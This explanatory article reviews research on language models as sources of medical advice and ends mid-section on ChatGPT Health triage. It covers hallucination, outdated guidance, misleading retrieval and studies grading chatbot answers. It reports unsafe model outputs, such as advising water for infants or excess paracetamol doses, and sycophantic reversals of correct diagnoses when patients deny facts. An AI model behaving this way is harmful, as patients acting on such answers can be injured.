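# Language models as sources of medical knowledge, and human curation of the health information they write

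## What is being claimed about language models and medical knowledge?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and hundreds of millions of people now ask them health questions. Two claims about this use recur in medicine and public health. The first is that the models are not reliable enough as sources of medical knowledge to give diagnoses or treatment advice. The second is that they can still improve the health information the public gets, as long as experts in health communication select, correct and approve what the models write.

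*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial published in March in eClinicalMedicine, a Lancet journal, makes a strong version of the first claim. The editors grant that models pass medical exams, but they call the models' performance in supporting clinical decisions "currently poor" and warn of misleading and dangerous answers. The second claim comes more from practice. Tatiana Lin of the Kansas Health Institute trains public health workers to use AI. She told The Nation's Health, a US public health newspaper, that AI gives agencies professional-quality messages without the cost of an outside firm, but that "strong human oversight remains essential".

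That oversight comes from a message curator, a health communication expert who selects, corrects and approves model-written messages before the public sees them. Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) experimented with vaccine messages from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and concluded in *Working with AI to persuade* that such models could be useful "only under systematic human review".

The first claim is that language models should not be used for diagnosis or treatment, and the second is about what they may safely do outside those areas. Both assume that nobody should trust a model's text without checking it. If models became dependable enough, curators would be an unnecessary expense. The permitted uses would be less safe than they appear if curators turned out to miss the models' errors.

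### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion). Given a passage of text, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on trillions of words of text, repeatedly adjusting the parameters to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Later, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the parameters towards the answers those people preferred. Some of the people judging answers to health questions are doctors. OpenAI reports in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' outputs over 600,000 times.

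When somebody asks a question, the question becomes the passage to continue. The model gives probabilities for the next word, the software picks a likely one and adds it to the passage, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps on hard problems, but they produce these steps word by word too.

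According to *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025), language models estimate likely continuations and do not check a clinically vetted knowledge base, so they can repeat and amplify falsehoods in a question or in the underlying sources. The likely continuation is usually true, because so much of the training text is true. When it is not, the result is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no source behind it. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, reviews cases in which models invented references and clinical details, often in the same confident tone as their correct answers. A checklist for public health communicators, described in The Nation's Health, includes confirming the citations in AI-written text, because some of the cited works may not exist.

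A model's training text also contains nothing written after a date called the training cutoff. Developers work around this with retrieval, in which a search program finds documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input. The model then answers from those documents as well as from its training. Retrieval supplies newer facts and gives the reader a source to open, but the search may find poor documents, and the model may summarize them inaccurately.

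In *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how one of their team was diagnosed with gallstones in an emergency room and told to watch his diet. He searched for "diet for gallstones" and got a clear AI-written summary, citing the Mayo Clinic, of a diet that would supposedly get rid of the stones. The Mayo Clinic article had described the diet in order to explain that it was ineffective and risky, but the summary left that out. Although the retrieval step had found a reputable source, the answer was still wrong in the way that mattered most to the patient.

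How much retrieval helps may also depend on the model. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), seven medical professionals compared ordinary answers with answers that drew on a medical curriculum, and their preferences differed significantly across models. The study concludes that people should not treat either kind of answer as an infallible tool for self-diagnosis.

### Consumer chatbots and medical products

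ChatGPT answers medical questions, but it runs on general-purpose models, which are built for any task and are neither designed nor approved as medical products. Nan explains that in the United States, an AI system can fall under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Such a system must be evaluated for safety and effectiveness, often with clinical validation. Public chatbots mostly operate outside these rules, so a chatbot could write the same paragraph about a rash as a regulated system without its maker having had to show that it was safe and effective.

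Products launched in 2026 have made this boundary harder to see. On 7 January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps, and opened it to a small group from a waiting list. Four days later its competitor Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*). Paying US subscribers can let Claude read their health records and lab results. Anthropic's listed uses include summarising a medical history, explaining test results in plain language and preparing questions for an appointment.

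OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to US adults, including free users, on 23 July. Someone had filed a suit to block it the day before, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026). By then OpenAI had stopped confining health to a separate area of ChatGPT. It explains in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 70 per cent of early users' health conversations took place outside that area, so connected records can now inform any conversation if the user permits it. The underlying models, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, are still general-purpose models with extra training on health.

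Neither company claims to replace a doctor. In its January announcement, OpenAI describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and in its July one it concedes that ChatGPT can still make mistakes. Anthropic designed Claude to add disclaimers and to send people to professionals for personal guidance. In these statements, OpenAI accepts much of the first claim about its own product. But in the January announcement it also credits physicians with shaping "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", a phrase the eClinicalMedicine editors highlighted. Advice about urgency is advice about disposition, the level of care a person should seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Such advice is hard to give without some guess at what is wrong.

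### What people ask, and how many ask

OpenAI's weekly count of people asking health questions rose from over 230 million in January 2026 to more than 300 million in July. The January figure came from the company's own analysis of de-identified conversations and covered "health and wellness", so it presumably includes requests for workout plans as well as questions about chest pain. OpenAI also estimated that in October, US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

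Polls measure the use of AI for health information independently of vendors. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32 per cent had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80 per cent) or used a search engine (68 per cent). However, many search engines now show AI summaries above their results, so some of the people using them were also reading model-written text. In a second survey in May, KFF (2026) found that 29 per cent used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent in June 2024.

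"Health information" covers four kinds of output that carry quite different risks. A person with gallstones might ask for any of them:

- General health information: "What are gallstones?"
- Explanation of a record or test result: "What does this line in my ultrasound report mean?"
- Diagnosis: "I have had a pain under my right ribs since dinner. What is it?"
- Treatment advice: "Can a diet get rid of the stones, or do I need the operation?"

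In KFF's March poll, 27 per cent of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, 19 per cent to have tests, lab results or diagnoses explained, and 19 per cent to understand or compare treatments. Sixteen per cent had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF did not count self-diagnosis separately, but some of the people who looked up symptoms were probably trying to diagnose themselves.

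The first claim is about diagnosis and treatment advice. The claim about the message curator concerns general health information, where many people receive the same text and an expert can read it first. Neither claim clearly covers explanations of test results. These are private, so no curator sees them, and explaining that a value is high can easily lead to suggesting why. People also move between these categories without noticing. The man who searched for a gallstone diet asked what looked like a general question and got something very close to treatment advice.

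A doctor may catch a bad answer later, but not always. In the March poll, 58 per cent of those who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a health professional. About one in five of all users of AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they turned to it, and a doctor is least likely to correct the answers these users get.

### Three readings of "lacks reliable medical knowledge"

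People who say that language models lack reliable medical knowledge can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

They may mean that the facts are not in the model. GPT-3 plainly lacked facts about COVID-19 vaccines, because its training text ended in 2019. A model that answers without retrieval can still lack a guideline change from last month. But the claim is hard to defend as a general description of models in late 2026. Exam results are the natural evidence, and models have been passing medical exams for some time.

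Another criticism is that models contain medical facts but do not reliably produce them. Karinshak and colleagues got a good vaccine message on one run and a useless one on another, using the same prompt. DeVerna and colleagues report that performance still varies with the provider, the model and the phrasing of the question, and that answers in other languages are substantially less accurate and less consistent than answers in English. A single exam score is weak evidence of reliability, because exam questions are complete and carefully worded. Better evidence comes from asking the same question many times in different words, and from watching ordinary people ask it. Nan cautions that findings from earlier generations of models may overstate some failures of newer ones, so a failure rate means little without the name of the model and the date of the test.

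The third meaning is that nobody can vouch for a given answer. An agency takes responsibility for its leaflet, as a doctor does for her advice, but usually nobody except the user has read a chatbot's reply. The user may not be able to judge it either. In KFF's May survey, 44 per cent of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI chatbots. Even if a model were right 99 times in 100, the user would have no way of knowing whether a particular answer was the wrong one.

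Better models reduce that problem, but a higher average score does not show which answers are wrong. Somebody has to take responsibility, either by testing a product for a defined use until its error rate is known and acceptable, as regulators ask of medical devices, or by reading the text before it goes out. Message curation takes the second approach, with a qualified person vouching for one particular text. It does not add facts to the model or make its answers more consistent.

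That only works if the person is qualified to judge. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public about using language models for information on vaccines, opioid use disorder and partner violence. One professional, a public health director, liked new technologies but was frightened by this one, and said of evaluating it, "I myself wouldn't feel like I know enough to ask the right questions".

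## Why can a model that passes medical exams still give false medical information?

Medical exam questions are complete and carefully worded, and they usually include the right answer among four or five options. People who ask about their own health leave facts out and use their own words. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models clinical cases in tidy medical prose, and five of the seven judged priorities correctly in 39 of 40 cases. The researchers also wrote versions closer to what doctors hear from patients. In one set, where the patient's story contradicted the test results, GPT-5 reversed more than a quarter of the judgements it had got right.

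Several faults can cause a model that passes medical exams to give false medical information. Giving the model good documents helps a lot with some of them and hardly at all with others.

### Likely text is not always true text

A language model writes probable words, and these are usually true when the training text states a fact thousands of times. If the fact appears only once or never, the model still produces something plausible, such as a dose or a reference, that may be false.

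Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that such errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing with another task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability, and one can count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. A model that sorts badly is giving some invalid statements too much probability, so it will sometimes write them. For an even mix of valid and invalid statements, the result is roughly:

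error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest where facts follow no pattern. In the paper's example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained on that text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. Much of medicine does follow patterns, but a drug's maximum dose can't be worked out from its name, and a rare disease may appear in only a handful of case reports.

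Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. Exam-style medical benchmarks tend to be scored this way, so tuning a model to do well on them also encourages it to guess.

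A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, then asked for the same fact in differently worded questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. They had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. When the researchers asked for the subject of the original sentence instead of its object, models struggled to produce the answer but could still pick it from a list, which is the easier skill that multiple-choice exams test. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored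 facts that they could not recall directly. These were encyclopedia facts, so the percentages may not apply to medicine.

Models are similarly weak on rare diseases. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which open-source models missed about 60 per cent of rare diseases, even when the prompt described the patient's features. In *DrugRAG* (2025), several models kept confusing Tavist with Tavist ND, which contains a different drug. Without retrieval, accuracy on that study's pharmacy questions ranged from 46 per cent for two small models to 92 per cent for GPT-5.

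Exact doses are even harder, because the model must recall a limit and then apply it. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, five times each. Most of the questions came from Reddit. In one case GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. That is within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg but exceeds the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

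GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2 per cent of the doses that the rules prohibited, while GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, approved 14.9 per cent. Much of this large gain in safety came from more cautious answers. The newer model identified 78.6 per cent of the questions that lacked essential information, against 9.5 per cent for the older model, but it approved only about half of the permitted doses. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 54.8 per cent for the newer model and 54.3 per cent for the older one. Kousar and colleagues took their rules from US package labels, which for some products set a lower daily limit than the general maximum, so a pharmacist might allow some of the doses that counted as errors.

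Giving models the label facts raised their accuracy but could make them overlook missing information. One Reddit user asked whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough, but didn't say when they had taken it. A model can't answer this from dosing limits alone and has to ask when the user took the first dose.

### Old guidance in a confident voice

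In 2014 a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the available trials, concluded that probiotics prevent severe necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in premature babies. The 2023 update rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials to inform policy. Mistral 24B, a model released in January 2025, endorsed the treatment when asked about it and cited the 2014 review.

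Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected this case and 511 others in which Cochrane had changed its verdict. The eight models they tested gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41 per cent of their answers. Training cutoffs explain only part of this, because most of the new verdicts came out before the models' cutoffs. The researchers also searched the publicly available training text of OLMo 2 and found that it mentioned older reviews more often than newer ones. An old finding has had more years than its replacement to spread through news stories, websites and later papers.

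All of those models are now old, but GPT-5 showed the same tendency to a lesser degree. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed, each offering both the current and the superseded advice. GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7 per cent of the time and the old advice 15.1 per cent. Across models, accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. A published cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to what a model knows, since the model may have learned little of the guidance issued in the year before it.

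As DeVerna and colleagues point out, a system can present outdated guidance with the same confidence as settled knowledge, so the answer itself may not reveal the problem. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from cancer care. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer. The 2025 edition removed it after the drug lost its US approval for that disease. A model whose training ended between the two editions would have been trained on the recommendation but not its removal.

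Retrieval can help a great deal when someone gives the model the right document. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases, designed so that the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines called for different treatment. Seven physicians rated the answers. Agreement with the 2024 guideline was 51 per cent when GPT-4 relied on its training and 91 per cent when it had access to the guideline.

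Finding the right document is harder. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools, one toolkit raised its accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the system found the correct guideline but also retrieved other web pages, and the researchers attribute the wrong answer to conflict between these sources.

Models sometimes fail to apply a change in medical guidance even when they are given the new evidence. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real changes, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0 per cent of the changes. Its advice was clinically correct in 91.6 per cent of cases, so about one answer in twelve was wrong. It reflected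 the whole change in 77.9 per cent of cases, though this figure is debatable because missing part of a change can be harmless and GPT-5 did most of the scoring. However, two clinicians who checked 300 responses found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

Medical guidance also varies by country. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mainly on US medical text may default to US conventions where diagnostic thresholds or approved drugs differ. Supplying the local guideline may not produce a correct answer, because the model may still rely on what it learned in training or follow a supplied document that is flawed.

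### Questions that contain a mistake

A person who types "symptoms of" followed by the name of a disease assumes that the disease exists. The likeliest continuation is a list of symptoms, because one usually follows those words, so a model may write one even if the disease does not exist. Training on human preferences may make this worse if people prefer answers that agree with them.

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and the AI search engine Perplexity. They chose 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. When they searched for a diagnosis by name alone, both systems mentioned the controversy every time they answered. When they searched for its symptoms, Google mentioned the controversy in 56 per cent of cases and Perplexity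 in 69 per cent. The systems plainly had access to this information, but left it out because the query did not call for it.

Retrieval can make this worse, because a search based on a mistaken assumption tends to find pages that share it. Wong and colleagues also asked why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. They compared the web pages behind each pair of answers using the Jaccard index, which is the number of pages the two answers had in common divided by the number of distinct pages across both. The index averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, so people who asked opposite questions about the same procedure would have received answers based on largely different evidence.

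Patients may also give the model false information about themselves. In one set of 40 cases from the stress test by Shen and colleagues, the patient's account conflicted with objective findings. One patient firmly denied drinking, though his blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver injury. GPT-5 made the correct diagnosis when the case contained no denial, but dropped it when the patient denied drinking. It reversed 27 per cent of its correct judgements in this way, compared with 15 per cent for Qwen3-Max, 10 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 6 per cent for DeepSeek.

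Shen and colleagues suspect that training for agreeableness causes the problem, but they did not test this, and GPT-5's 27 per cent is only nine cases. The spread between models still suggests that developers can reduce the fault. Extra medical training did not reduce it. A small Qwen model reversed 27 per cent of its correct judgements, and a version further trained on medical text reversed half.

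### Wording, tone and language

A language model answers a question by continuing the text it is given, so rewording the question slightly changes the probability of every possible continuation, though the answer usually stays the same. The stress test measured how often the answer changed, and its result for everyday language favours the newer models. Shen and colleagues replaced medical terms with phrases such as "I've been throwing up blood" and checked whether the models still recognised how urgent the case was. The four large models each changed only about 5 per cent of their correct judgements, while the small model with extra medical training changed 29 per cent.

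Emotional language had a less predictable effect. The researchers added phrases such as "I am absolutely terrified" and scored how well each model picked out the clinical facts. GPT-5's score fell by 39 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose by 25 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40 per cent. The scoring penalises long answers, so part of GPT-5's fall could reflect longer replies to frightened patients. The researchers also tested 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex, age or place of residence, in ways that should not have affected the judgement. DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro each gave inconsistent judgements in 4 pairs, and GPT-5 in 7.

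The test is limited because clinicians at a single institution wrote the cases, another language model did most of the marking, and the results for GPT-5 may not hold for the models that have since replaced it. The test is better evidence that clean cases hide differences between models than it is for any particular ranking.

A model's accuracy on health questions can depend on the language used. For *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer took 1,975 health and nutrition claims that UK or EU regulators had authorised, of the kind that might appear on a food label, and produced versions in 21 languages. They asked seven models, three times each, whether the evidence supported the claim, and scored the majority answer. Accuracy was about 97 per cent in English and slightly higher in Portuguese, but about 92 per cent in Korean and 89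 per cent in Persian. It was generally lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English. The likely reason is that the training text is mostly English.

All of those claims were true, so a model that accepted every claim would have scored 100 per cent. The lower Persian score means models rejected more true claims in Persian. It does not show whether they accepted more false ones, which would be the greater danger.

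Garg and Fetzer also gave the models 9,088 true and false public health claims in English, and error rates ranged from 28 to 44 per cent. The models did best on short, direct claims that named a source, such as those beginning "The CDC says", and worst on the long, hedged sentences of scientific abstracts. So wording mattered at least as much as language. The newest of the seven models was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models because of their cost, so the gaps may well be narrower in late 2026.

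### Accurate quotations, misleading answers

Retrieval is meant to reduce hallucination by having chatbots summarise and cite authoritative sources instead of relying on "memory". *Quality and safety of artificial intelligence generated health information* (Sorich, Menz and Hopkins, 2024) called this a promising strategy. Wong and colleagues accept that it can produce accurate sentences, but argue that those sentences can still add up to a misleading answer.

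People usually ask health questions because they have a decision to make. A retrieval system searches for sentences that answer the question as worded. It takes them from documents written for a wider purpose, often to weigh a risk against a benefit or to warn readers against a treatment. The reader, who sees only those sentences, then draws a conclusion that the full document would have prevented.

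One example is an answer to the search "should i get double mastectomy". It stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons such as avoiding the cancer's return. But according to the cited page, a double mastectomy has no preventive advantage over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. Another answer described a rise in undiagnosed diabetes from 10.3 to 11.6 per cent as a "significant increase". The source had used "significant" in its statistical sense, which does not indicate the size of a change.

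The gallstone summary that DeVerna and colleagues describe fits this account. It could match the Mayo Clinic page sentence by sentence and still reverse its advice. A reader who checked only that the citation was real would have missed the error.

To measure how often answers left out context, Wong and colleagues asked both search systems about the complications of the 28 procedures, which included routine ones such as breast biopsies. Only 4 per cent of Google's answers and 5 per cent of Perplexity's gave a figure for how often complications occur, and only 6 and 10 per cent, respectively, mentioned the procedure's benefits. Someone awaiting a biopsy would typically have seen only a list of possible complications.

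One objection is that systems should return what people ask for. A patient who wants a list of complications may already know the benefits, and adding unrequested context is patronising. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for what confirms their beliefs, that even good health literacy does not fully protect them, and that experts can use specialised tools. The objection has some force against long lectures about benefits, but much less against complication rates, which would add only a few words to each item and which almost anyone deciding on an operation would want.

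Others would prefer search engines to show only links to trusted health sites. Wong and colleagues agree that ordinary search was safer than the AI answers they tested, but they doubt that people will go back to it, because many medical pages are too dense for the public to use and AI summaries meet a need.

Their evidence has weaknesses. The researchers generated the questions from templates, a language model did most of the coding, and they did not measure what readers actually concluded. The systems date from early 2025 or before. The gallstone case, published in May 2026, suggests that the problem persists in newer systems, but it is one anecdote. A better search engine would not necessarily fix the problem, because the search had found a good page in both the mastectomy and gallstone cases.

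A model can also repeat false information from its training text or search results, and DeVerna and colleagues warn that people can set up websites to make this happen.

### Is this a lack of knowledge?

A defender of the models could accept all of this and still argue that they have medical knowledge. Most of the failures above happened in systems that contained the correct information or had been given it. Google's summaries mentioned the controversy over a diagnosis when the question was neutral, and GPT-5 diagnosed the liver disease until the patient objected. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites many benchmarks in which leading models match or exceed clinicians.

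Doctors have the same weaknesses. They forget rare diseases, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* notes that many physicians don't know the current guidelines because there are so many, they change often, and time is short. The NHS evaluation estimates that medication errors kill between 1,700 and 22,000 people a year in the UK, and the width of that range shows how poorly these deaths are measured. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) gives a US figure of 7,000 to 9,000. Websites aren't a reliable standard either, since the models picked up much of their outdated medicine from the web. A parent searching for probiotics and premature babies could easily find the 2014 review too.

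This reply refutes the idea that the models are medically ignorant, but it gives less support to the idea that they are dependable. Human error shows that perfection is the wrong standard, not that chatbots err less, and the UK deaths arise from a system that issues over 1.2 billion prescriptions a year. The models also fail where people don't expect them to. *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing, describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked facts stated in the patient's record, such as a documented allergy. An exam is a reasonable test of a doctor because someone who has mastered difficult pharmacology can normally also read an allergy note. A language model's success at the harder task predicts success at the easier one less reliably.

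People who say a model "lacks reliable medical knowledge" may mean any of three things. The first, that the model doesn't contain the facts, is now true only for recent changes in guidance and some rare conditions. The second, that models don't reliably produce the facts they contain, is still true, and nearly all the evidence above supports it. The third, that nobody can vouch for a particular answer, is also still true, because it never depended on how much the model contained. Asking the model again is a weak check. In the dosing test by Kousar and colleagues, GPT-5.6-terra's repeated answers agreed 93.6 per cent of the time, although it was right on only 54.8 per cent of the questions.

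## How often are the answers wrong or unsafe?

Researchers first tested language models in medicine by giving them exams. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, models had matched or beaten clinicians on licensing exams and come close to specialists at working out the possible diagnoses for a case, as Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif recount in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Scores this high make it hard to tell models apart, and they poorly predict how a model will answer a patient.

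*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) compares a medical licensing exam question with questions people type into search engines. The exam question describes a 46-year-old woman with double vision. It lists her weight loss, pulse, blood pressure, thyroid size and tremor, then offers four explanations, one of them correct. The patients' questions include "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" and "How do you treat white patches?" To answer the second, a doctor would first have to ask where the patches are.

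In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 questions, models write their own answers instead of picking from multiple choices. Doctors wrote a rubric for each question, listing things a good answer should contain or avoid. A second model checks the answer against each item and adds or deducts points. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 0.61 on a sample of the questions. This score doesn't show how many answers were wrong or unsafe, because a safe answer loses points if it leaves out something on the rubric, and a dangerous one may lose none if the rubric doesn't mention the danger.

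The o3 score comes from *When Rubrics Fail*, in which Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss dangerous errors. They had another model insert a single error into each of o3's answers, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient must not take, and leave the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80 per cent of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored each original answer and its altered version with the same rubric.

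Farrow and colleagues measured how often the rubric ranked the original answer above its damaged copy. The most common result was a tie, which they counted as half, so chance would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with about two rubric items per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, scored little better than chance. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, because nobody writing a rubric can list every wrong number in advance. Checking each claim against a web search caught roughly three-quarters of a set of errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged something in 55 per cent of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were justified.

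A rising HealthBench score is therefore good evidence that answers cover more of what doctors want, but weak evidence that they contain fewer invented facts. Someone qualified has to read the answers to check for those.

### Doctors grading everyday questions

Draelos and colleagues collected 222 questions seeking advice about diagnosis or treatment in adult medicine, children's health and women's health. In the last four months of 2024 they typed each question into the public websites of four chatbots, which were running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and, for nearly all of Meta's answers, Llama 3.1. Fifteen doctors graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write, and "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

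The share of problematic answers was 21.6 per cent for Claude, 27.5 per cent for Gemini, 31.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 43.2 per cent for Llama. Claude had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 5.0 per cent, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 13.5 per cent, slightly above Llama's 13.1 per cent. Several chatbots recommended giving water to infants, which can be fatal. GPT-4o suggested gently shaking a child's head to get playdough out of an ear.

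The most common fault was failing to ask for information that the advice depended on. All four chatbots did badly on "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?", because the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. When a parent asked about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o didn't check that the object was a penny and not a button battery, which looks similar and needs urgent removal. Some doctors would consider that standard harsh, because a parent who says "penny" has usually seen the coin.

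Draelos and colleagues calculate that even a 5 per cent rate would produce more than two million unsafe answers a month. The estimate is right only if the questions people ask are as risky as those in the test, and the researchers left out requests for plain information because those are less dangerous. They also note that nobody knows how often doctors' written answers are unsafe, though they expect the rate to be far below 5 per cent.

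In a competition at Pennsylvania State University the same autumn, 34 students and staff put 212 real or imagined health problems to a chatbot of their choice. Nine board-certified physicians divided up the answers and scored each from 0 to 5 for validity and for harm. About two-thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the rest from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* counts an answer as accurate if it scored at least 3 for validity, which the scale labels "average", and 76.2 per cent did. Only 67.3 per cent had harm scores low enough to count as not harmful, so some answers must have been both accurate by this definition and harmful. GPT-4o did better than the others, with 84.6 per cent of its answers accurate and 80.8 per cent not harmful, but it gave only 26 answers.

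The competition offered $1,000 for the entry whose answers the physicians rated most harmful, so some participants had an incentive to seek out harmful answers. *Calling Doctor GPT*, a Penn State press statement, reports that the chatbots erred about twice as often as human physicians. But the nine physicians graded only chatbot answers, so the comparison is with doctors who faced different questions.

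Nicholas Tiller and colleagues reported a much higher rate in BMJ Open. In February 2025 they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, and two experts rated every answer. They counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person towards ineffective treatment or harm. Of the 250 answers, 30 per cent were somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic, and the chatbots gave nearly all of them with confidence and few caveats.

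The choice of questions explains much of this. The team picked fields full of misinformation, such as stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and worded its prompts to push the models towards bad advice. It acknowledges in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists some of the questions, including "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?" He lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022. Grok 2 did worst, with 58 per cent of its answers problematic, according to ScienceAlert. The press release gives the same figure for "highly problematic" answers, which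 looks like a mistake.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models. In July 2026, the consumer versions of ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 were given 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. A third of the questions described emergencies, a third described problems that needed a doctor within three days, and a third were routine. Before seeing any answers, a panel of clinicians wrote down what a good answer to each question must contain, which warning signs it must mention and how urgently the patient needed care. Two respiratory physicians then graded the answers blind, and a third settled some of their disagreements.

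| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Advice not urgent enough, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Advice not urgent enough, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that such chatbots may suit some low-risk educational tasks but should not decide on their own about emergencies, changes of medication or oxygen settings. Their question set has far more emergencies than a chatbot would normally receive, so the overall rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user gets dangerous advice about a cough. The high share of emergencies does not inflate the rate in the emergency row.

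### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

Under-triage means giving advice that is less urgent than the condition needs. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI's health product under-triaged 51.6 per cent of emergencies, a figure that was widely repeated that year.

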